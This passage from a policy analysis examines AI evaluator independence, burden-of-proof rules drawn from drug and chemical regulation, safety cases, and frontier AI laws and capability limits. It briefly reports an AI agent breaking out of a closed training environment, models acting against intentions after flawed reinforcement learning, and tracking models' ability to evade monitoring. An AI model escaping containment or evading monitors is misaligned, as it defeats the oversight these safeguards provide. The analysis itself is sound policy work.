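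NTIA's *Ecosystem Requirements*, part of a 2024 US government report on AI accountability, quoted an estimate of a "substantial gap" between the demand for experts in responsible AI and the supply. Evaluators also recruit from the same pool as the companies they evaluate, so an evaluator's best staff are likely to get job offers from those companies. Barnes wrote that METR's hiring depended partly on raising enough money to compete with the soaring pay at AI companies.

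This is a good argument against a lifetime ban on former employees, who know where to look for problems, but a much weaker one for letting someone evaluate a company while negotiating a job there. A rule against job talks until some months after publication would delay a few people's job moves and exclude hardly anyone from evaluating. OpenAI's protocols for its embedded assessors include cooling-off periods, so such a rule appears workable.

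Evaluators could also draw on the expertise of people with company ties without letting them decide the conclusions. Bak-Coleman notes that American heart associations let panel members with relevant company ties join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations those ties affect. Similarly, a former OpenAI engineer could explain how the company's monitoring works and leave the conclusions to colleagues.

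Neither rule would address the broader complaint that most evaluators share the same donors and outlook. Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives also see the existing groups as too close to the top companies, and critics have attacked some of them for links to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded much AI safety work. If charities mainly fund people who already worry about losing control of AI, their funding could skew the field as industrial selection does, leaving other dangers unexamined even if the evaluators' work is honest and careful. Embedding several organisations with different concerns, as the open letter recommends, would help only if some of them did not share these donors and this outlook.

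### Other ways to choose and pay evaluators

Developers currently decide when to engage third-party assessors and how deep the assessments go. The industry's own association, the Frontier Model Forum, takes this for granted in its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), which describes developers engaging assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce useful results. A developer knows a lot about where testing would be informative, but it also knows where the results would be embarrassing.

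Four alternatives would change who chooses, who pays or what the evaluator can see.

| Design | Who selects | Who pays | Access to unreleased models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral assignment with pooled fees | A body independent of the developer | Developers collectively | From developers that take part |
| Government testing institutes | Officials | Taxpayers | By agreement, unless the law requires it |
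| Accredited private auditors | Often the developer, from an approved list | Often the developer | If the law makes audits compulsory |
| Legal protection for outside researchers | Researchers themselves | Their universities or donors | Usually none |

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes the first design. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors, collect fees from companies that opt in, and assign auditors to audits neutrally. The assignment could be random, as in Gujarat, or could take auditors' skills into account. The federation, a think tank that doesn't sell audits, argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent, so private auditors should do the testing under government supervision. However, the same political pressure could affect the clearinghouse, and a developer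 with something to hide has little reason to opt in.

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes giving the pooled money to an independent nonprofit instead. Assessors would need good internal security and a record of finding flaws in AI systems. Industry, academics and nonprofits would help set the requirements. Under this plan, companies could not reward a particular assessor directly, but they could still push for requirements that suit the assessors they prefer.

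Several governments have set up testing institutes. An international network of them has completed its first guidance for third-party evaluators, according to Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). A developer can't cut a public institute's budget or hire a friendlier one, but it may be able to refuse access, and ministers who want AI investment may prefer not to hear bad news. Government and private evaluation also overlap, since UK AISI helps fund the private evaluator METR.

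Accredited private auditors have more political support. Lawmakers in California and dozens of countries want compulsory AI audits, according to News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). The software vendor Airia describes a US draft that would have state-licensed auditors examine large developers twice a year. The auditors could not have a direct business relationship with the developer, and they would be protected from civil liability for their conclusions. This protection would stop a developer from suing over a critical audit, but it would also cover an auditor who carelessly approved a dangerous system.

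Some supporters of private audits would gain from them. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that Miles Brundage founded to promote outside auditing, has proposed four levels of assurance for frontier models. Its donors include the AI Underwriting Company, an insurer that could use audits to price its policies, according to AllMind. AVERI plans to work on standards and policy, not to sell audits. Apollo sells evaluations and campaigns for companies to use more of them.

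Legal protection would help people whom no developer has chosen as evaluators. In 2024, researchers led by Shayne Longpre of MIT asked AI companies to promise not to sue or suspend people who test their products in good faith. Such a promise would cost little and would open evaluation to researchers outside the small circle of established evaluators. But they would normally see only released products, so they could not check what happens during training or internal use. Legal protection would therefore work best alongside one of the other designs.

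None of the four designs specifies what happens after a bad finding. OpenAI's board committee will receive Transluce's full findings but has not promised to act on them, and the White House accord leaves compliance reviews to the companies' own boards. The Belfer Center researchers found that developers rarely document a response publicly. A law could require a developer to answer each serious finding in writing by a fixed date, and to give a regulator its reasons if it disagrees. It could also bar the developer from releasing the model until the regulator accepts the answer.

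## Rules on who must prove safety

A law that kept an AI model off the market until a regulator accepted the developer's evidence would put the burden of proof on the developer. That phrase covers three questions, which different laws answer in different combinations:

1. Who has to produce the evidence?
2. How strong must it be?
3. What happens to the product while the evidence is missing?

The answer to the third question can decide the outcome. In the 1950s, cigarette companies kept selling cigarettes because nobody had settled whether smoking caused cancer. Today, a drug company has to wait to sell a new medicine if its safety is equally unsettled.

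### Drug and chemical laws and their results

From 1938, US drug companies had to send the FDA evidence of safety before selling a new drug, but the drug could go on sale automatically if the agency did not object in time. Congress abolished automatic approval in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. The same law required companies to provide "substantial evidence", from well-controlled studies, that a drug worked.

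The new standard also applied to drugs already on sale. By 1984 the FDA had dealt with nearly all of the 3,443 products under review and had found 1,051 of them ineffective. Doctors had prescribed these for years because no one had been required to show that they worked.

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 left most of the burden of proof with the US government. It let about 62,000 existing chemicals stay on the market without review. A company had to notify the EPA 90 days before making a new chemical, but it did not have to test the chemical first. Only about 15 percent of notices included any health or safety test data. The EPA could order tests only after showing that a chemical might pose an unreasonable risk or that exposure was substantial, and it often struggled to show either without tests.

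In three decades the EPA required tests of about 200 existing chemicals and restricted five. In 1989, after ten years of preparation, it issued a ban on most uses of asbestos. An appeals court threw out most of the ban two years later, partly because the agency had not shown that a less burdensome rule would be inadequate.

Congress rewrote the law in 2016. The EPA now has to reach a conclusion about the risk of each new chemical before a company can make it. The agency can also order tests more easily. To restrict a chemical already on sale, it still has to show an unreasonable risk, but it no longer has to choose the least burdensome remedy. In 2024 it banned the only type of asbestos that companies still imported. The reform also gave the agency far more work. From 2017 to 2022 it finished fewer than a tenth of its new-chemical reviews within 90 days, according to the Government Accountability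 Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

The EU's chemicals law, REACH, took effect in 2007 with the slogan "no data, no market". A company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a chemical per year must register it and supply safety data, with more tests for larger quantities. The rule covers chemicals already on the market as well as new ones, and companies have registered more than 20,000 substances.

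| Law | Who produces the evidence | What the evidence must show | While it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| US drugs, since 1962 | Company | The drug works and is safe enough for its use | The drug stays off the market |
| US chemicals, 1976–2016 | Mostly the EPA, which had to justify ordering tests | The chemical poses an unreasonable risk | The company can sell it |
| US chemicals, since 2016 | Company, if the EPA orders tests | New chemicals: unreasonable risk is unlikely. Existing ones: there is an unreasonable risk | New chemicals wait, existing ones stay on sale |
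| EU chemicals (REACH) | Company | The hazards, and how users can control them | No sale without registration |

REACH produced far more data than the 1976 American law, but much of it was poor. The European Chemicals Agency checks that every registration is complete but examines only some closely. In 2018, about three-quarters of the 286 registrations it examined lacked important safety information. The agency picks registrations that look doubtful, so the share among all registrations may be lower. Companies could generally keep selling their chemicals while they filled the gaps.

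The FDA and the European Chemicals Agency both rely on company data. FDA statisticians reanalyse the results of drug trials, but no official reads most REACH files in detail. A rule that makes companies supply evidence therefore achieves much less if the regulator doesn't have the staff to check it.

### Notifying studies before they begin

A company that must prove its product safe has a reason to produce evidence, but also a reason to leave out unfavorable results. Pesticide companies were under this requirement when they left brain-toxicity studies out of the files they submitted to European regulators.

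The EU's Regulation 2019/1381 deals with this second problem for pesticides, food additives and other products that EFSA assesses. It works as follows.

1. Before a study starts, the company tells EFSA its title and scope, the name of the laboratory, and the planned start and end dates. The laboratory notifies EFSA separately.
2. When the company applies for approval, EFSA compares the studies in the file with the notifications.
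3. If a notified study is missing, or the file contains a study that nobody notified, the company has to give a valid reason. Otherwise the application is invalid.
4. The company can correct the problem and apply again, but EFSA then waits six months before it starts checking whether the new application is valid.

Delay is a well-chosen penalty because six months of lost sales could cost a company more than a fine, and officials don't have to prove that anyone meant to hide anything. EFSA also publishes the studies, apart from confidential details, and asks the public whether other relevant evidence exists. In exceptional cases, the Commission can ask EFSA to order its own study to verify the company's results.

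The law has gaps. It covers only studies meant to support an EU application, so a company does not have to notify EFSA of a study it runs only for another country's regulator. Laboratories outside the EU have to notify EFSA only if an agreement with their country provides for it. A notification also contains much less than a full analysis plan, so it will reveal a missing study more reliably than a change to a study's main outcome.

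### The costs of demanding proof

Strict rules can also kill people by keeping good products from those who need them. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure this harm for the 1962 drug law. Companies introduced about 40 new drugs a year in the United States in the decade before the law and about 16 a year in the rest of the 1960s. Peltzman used earlier trends in the drug market to predict how many would have appeared without the law, and attributed nearly all of the difference to the law. Judging by sales, he found little sign that the drugs introduced after 1962 were better. He estimated that the law cost patients the equivalent of a 5 to 10 percent tax on prescriptions.

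His critics pointed out that the number of new drugs had started falling before 1962 and also fell in other countries. Many of the missing drugs might have been minor variations on existing ones. Sales are also a questionable measure of a drug's value, since the 1,051 ineffective products had buyers too, and the case for the law was that doctors could not tell which drugs worked.

A comparison with Britain, which had looser rules at the time, suggests Peltzman was partly right. In 1978 the economists Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas estimated that the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain. The law could explain the extra American decline, but something else must have caused the decline both countries shared.

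Some of the delay comes from a shortage of reviewers. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to pay for more staff, and reviews became much faster. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that earlier access to drugs had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that at most 56,000 had been lost to drugs that later proved unsafe. Congress did not lower the standard of proof to speed up reviews, but an agency that depends on industry fees may become too eager to please the companies that pay them.

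Delaying a useful AI model could likewise lead to deaths, for instance by slowing medical research. But a bad drug mostly harms the people who take it, while a dangerous model could harm people who never agreed to use it. The right balance between caution and speed may therefore be different for AI.

A second objection is that nobody can prove the absence of harm. If a model fails dangerously once in every 1,000 uses, the chance that 3,000 tests would reveal no failure is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. By the usual 95 percent standard, 3,000 tests without a failure therefore rule out only failure rates above 1 in 1,000. A model used 10 million times a day could still fail 10,000 times a day. Ruling out rates above one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure, and even those would provide little evidence about uses unlike those tested.

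This objection is a good reason not to require certainty, but safety laws seldom do. The FDA asks whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks, and US law on pesticide residues in food requires a "reasonable certainty" of no harm. For AI, a regulator would have to decide what failure rate is tolerable and what evidence could support it. Testing alone will rarely be enough when a single failure could be catastrophic.

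The third objection is that large companies can best afford to comply. A $5 million safety file costs 0.1% of a year's sales for a company with $5 billion in revenue, but 10% for one with $50 million. REACH reduces the problem by charging small companies lower fees and requiring companies that register the same chemical to share animal studies. Most American AI safety laws exempt smaller developers from their main duties. These exemptions protect competition, but a small developer might also build something dangerous. California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024 partly on the grounds that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the large ones it covered, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI rules up to June 2026 by the think tank CSIS.

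### Whether to wait for evidence of harm from AI

Newsom also said that rules on AI had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". Zoe Lofgren and other California members of Congress had opposed the bill because they saw little scientific evidence that advanced models could cause mass casualties. Martin Casado, of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted no new kind of regulation until researchers understood how much risk AI adds beyond that of existing computer systems. In *AI Snake Oil*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe are meaningless because there are no past cases to calibrate them against.

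*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, by Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, collects these statements and argues that waiting for evidence can prevent it from ever appearing. Companies disclose selectively, and lawyers advise them not to write down dangers because an opponent could later use the record in court. Good results can also precede a disaster, as when the space shuttle Challenger completed nine missions before breaking apart on its tenth.

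The three researchers distinguish substantive rules, which limit what a developer may do, from process rules, which govern how the developer goes about it. A ban on a food ingredient is a substantive rule, while a nutrition label requirement is a process rule. They accept that limited evidence can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but consider it a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these produce the missing evidence. They list 15 such measures, including registering models with the government, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. In February 2025 they judged that the United States had fully adopted only one, a government AI institute.

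The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. The 2024 article that called for "science- and evidence-based" AI policy, several of whose authors had undisclosed company ties, demanded a high standard of evidence only for "highly committal" policies. Registration and incident reports hardly fit that description. The main remaining disagreement is whether process rules would remain a light burden. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell admit that the information these rules produce might lead to stricter rules later, but reply that legislators would then be acting on evidence, as their opponents want.

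They also set a passage from the Lofgren letter beside old statements about tobacco and climate change, and invite readers to guess which is which. The resemblance is a reason to ask who benefits from delay, but it doesn't show that the letter was wrong, because a demand for more evidence can be a stalling tactic or sound advice depending on the dispute. A bigger weakness of their proposal is that paperwork alone can't stop a dangerous release. If the first serious harm from a model were sudden and irreversible, a good record of how it happened would come too late to prevent it.

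After his veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) treated historical analysis, modelling and simulation as evidence, along with observed harm. It drew on the histories of tobacco and energy companies, whose own scientists had studied dangers that the companies disputed in public. Its recommendations, such as more transparency, outside evaluation and protection for whistleblowers, would make it harder for AI developers to do the same, but would not require them to prove a model safe before releasing it.

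### Affirmative safety and safety cases

In a 2024 paper on "affirmative safety", Akash Wasil and colleagues, including Krueger, proposed requiring developers of high-risk AI to show that their activities keep risks below levels set by a regulator. Developers would also have to provide evidence about their organisation, such as its safety culture and emergency plans. Under developers' own existing safety policies, each company decides how much risk is acceptable.

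A developer could present this evidence as a safety case. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the early 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. Joshua Clymer and colleagues (2024) described four kinds of argument for an AI safety case: the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, outside controls would prevent one, the model would not cause one even if it could, or trustworthy AI advisers judge it safe. The first argument becomes harder to support as models become more capable.

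In an invented example that relies on outside controls, a developer claims that at most one user a year will get serious help with a weapon from the public version of its model.

| Step in the argument | Evidence | Choices that could bias it |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 users a year will try to get such help | Last year's usage records | Counting only the attempts that the company's own software recognised |
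| A filter stops 99 percent of them | Hired testers spent two hours each trying to get past it | Who the testers were, how long they had, which languages they used and which version they tested |
| Staff stop 90 percent of the rest in time | A drill with fake suspicious accounts | Making the fake accounts easy to spot |

The filter lets through 10 of the 1,000 users and staff catch nine of those, which leaves one. The developer has met its target.

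Suppose more skilled testers, given a month, found that the filter stops only 95 percent of attempts. Then 50 users would get through. People clever enough to beat the filter may also be good at hiding from staff, so staff might catch only half of them. Then 25 users a year would get past both the filter and staff, instead of one. If the records had also missed half of the attempts, the number would be 50.

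A developer could defend each of its original choices, and nobody has falsified anything. Before the argument began, it also set the target of one user a year itself and limited the claim to the public version, so the case does not cover a stolen copy or misuse by the company's own staff. The choice of version to test can matter too. AI Frontiers cites reports that Meta may have submitted a specially tuned model to a public benchmark and then released a different one.

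A reviewer of this safety case could at least see how much depends on the filter and ask for a better test of it. But the format helps only if the reviewer is looking for mistakes. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing 14 people. Its manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently prepared the aircraft's safety case. An official review found that the people involved had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, and called their work "a lamentable job from start to finish". More than 40 percent of the hazards were still marked as open when the company handed the case over.

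The strongest argument against requiring safety cases for AI is that nobody may know how to write a convincing one for a very capable model, in which case the requirement would amount to a ban. Supporters would answer that a developer who can't explain why a model is safe should not release it. That answer is persuasive for a model that could plausibly cause a catastrophe, but much less so for one that resembles models people already use safely. A sensible rule would therefore require stronger evidence for models that could do more harm, as REACH requires more tests on chemicals that companies sell in larger quantities.

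### What AI laws require

Three American states have enacted laws on frontier AI, and none requires a developer to prove to an official that a model is safe. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. When they release a model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments, including the role outside evaluators played. Every three months, they must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models.

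Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, points out that neither law specifies tests that developers must run. A developer can thus comply by writing an undemanding framework and following it. AI Frontiers had argued that holding companies to their own stated standards would be a key step. SB 53 does this, but it lets the companies set those standards.

New York's RAISE Act began as a stricter bill. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul objected that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The final version, which she signed on 27 March 2026, closely follows California's law and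 takes effect on 1 January 2027. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes both laws as "trust but verify".

New York gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with California's 15 days, and can fine repeat offenders up to $3 million. It also forbids large developers to operate without a current statement on file with the state. Like REACH's "no data, no market" rule, this makes operating conditional on a filing, but the New York statement lists the developer's owners, addresses and contacts rather than evidence of safety.

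Illinois went further with SB 315, which requires outside evaluation. California and New York legislators had considered the same requirement and dropped it, and CSIS reports fierce opposition to the New York version. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right place to start because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. That speed is a good reason to keep specific tests out of a statute, but a regulator could update a list of tests without new legislation.

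The EU's AI Act covers more models, because its strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Act's timetable gives the Commission the power to fine developers from August 2026. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, but it has to justify the order.

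A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply with the Act. Developers that sign it promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, and to send the EU's AI Office a report on it. They also promise to use outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or they can't find anyone suitable. The code comes closer to requiring a safety case than any of the American state laws, but the developer still sets the criteria and decides whether they have been met. A developer that doesn't sign has to show that it complies in some other way.

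The US federal government briefly considered going further. After Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model in April 2026 because of its hacking ability, White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said officials were studying an order under which companies would release such models "after they've been proven safe". The order issued in June only set up a voluntary scheme for giving the government early access to models, according to CSIS. That month the government also used export controls to block non-US citizens from using two Anthropic models. It can evidently stop the use of a model quickly, even though it has no general rule on what a developer must prove.

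Two federal proposals were pending in early December 2026. The FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties introduced in the House in July, would require risk-management frameworks, incident reports and independent audits, with duties that depend on a developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Its sponsors took it from a broader bill, the Great American AI Act, according to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026). A draft by Senate negotiators would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January.

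| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Main demand on developers | Must an official accept the evidence before release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Disclosure, and following their own framework | No |
| New York RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | Disclosure, and following their own framework | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted | Disclosure and outside evaluation | No |
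| EU AI Act | In force | Evaluating and reducing risks | No |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Judging risks acceptable before going ahead | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Pending bill | Disclosure and independent audits | Not in the sponsors' summary |
| Senate proposal | Draft | A duty of care | Not necessarily, but the government could block a model |

The Senate proposal shows why the three questions need separate answers. A power to block unsafe models resembles drug approval, but its effect would depend on who has to prove what. If officials had to show that a model was dangerous before blocking it, they could end up in the EPA's position under the 1976 chemicals law, needing evidence that only the company could produce. If the developer had to show that the model was safe, officials could wait for better evidence. As in the approval model, a strict standard announced in advance would also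 give the developer a reason to choose more informative tests.

### Voluntary pauses and capability limits

Developers can promise to hold a model back even if no law requires it. From 2023, Anthropic's safety policy committed the company to pausing the training of more capable models if it could not put the necessary safeguards in place. This put the burden of proof on Anthropic, which also judged whether it had met that burden.

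Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. It also said that evaluators often could not tell clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that a company could not achieve some of the strongest safeguards alone, such as security against the best-equipped governments. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and relies more on published risk reports.

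The argument about competitors has some force, because a pause by one company might delay dangerous AI only slightly. But Anthropic knew it had competitors when it made the promise. A commitment to pause is most useful when it is hard to keep, and a company that can drop it at that point gives outsiders little assurance. The difficulty of measuring thresholds could also be a reason to pause, just as the FDA doesn't normally approve a drug when its trial is inconclusive.

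OpenAI's proposal of 30 November 2026 tries to address competition between developers by setting limits that would apply to all of them. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, argue for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Developers could pass each limit only by showing that they had adequate safeguards, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Altman and Brockman add that OpenAI paused training and testing of its strongest models in September, after an AI agent broke out of a closed training environment, and that it did so "at a real competitive cost" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

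OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, with lower values being better. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity instead, called loss.

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers base shared limits partly on loss. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but described three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, summarises these drawbacks.

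First, loss reflects only the initial stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It doesn't reflect what the model gains from reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards it for solving problems. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model, so a limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first, even though o3 scored higher on Anthropic's internal measure of overall ability (149 versus 137).

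Second, a developer could change its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. Third, limiting only the first stage would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic says flaws in some of its reinforcement learning tasks contributed to recent incidents.

Kaplan would also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These measures cover more of what makes a model dangerous, but they are harder to define. METR's estimates of the speed-up at Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and a company close to a limit could pick a method that kept it under.

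OpenAI's proposal answers the third question about the burden of proof, because a developer would have to stop at each limit until it had shown adequate safeguards. It says much less about the other two. Constantin notes that it does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a developer that ignored the rules. Developers would presumably produce the evidence themselves, and nobody has defined "adequate". The White House accord doesn't fill these gaps, since it asks developers to appoint auditors but not to prove that their models are safe.

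Without outside checks, shared limits would also do little about the problem that led Anthropic to abandon its own promise. A developer that suspects its rivals are exceeding a limit will hesitate to stop there. If Kaplan is right that a company can easily worsen its loss figure, rivals could not rely on the published numbers, and somebody would have to inspect the training itself.
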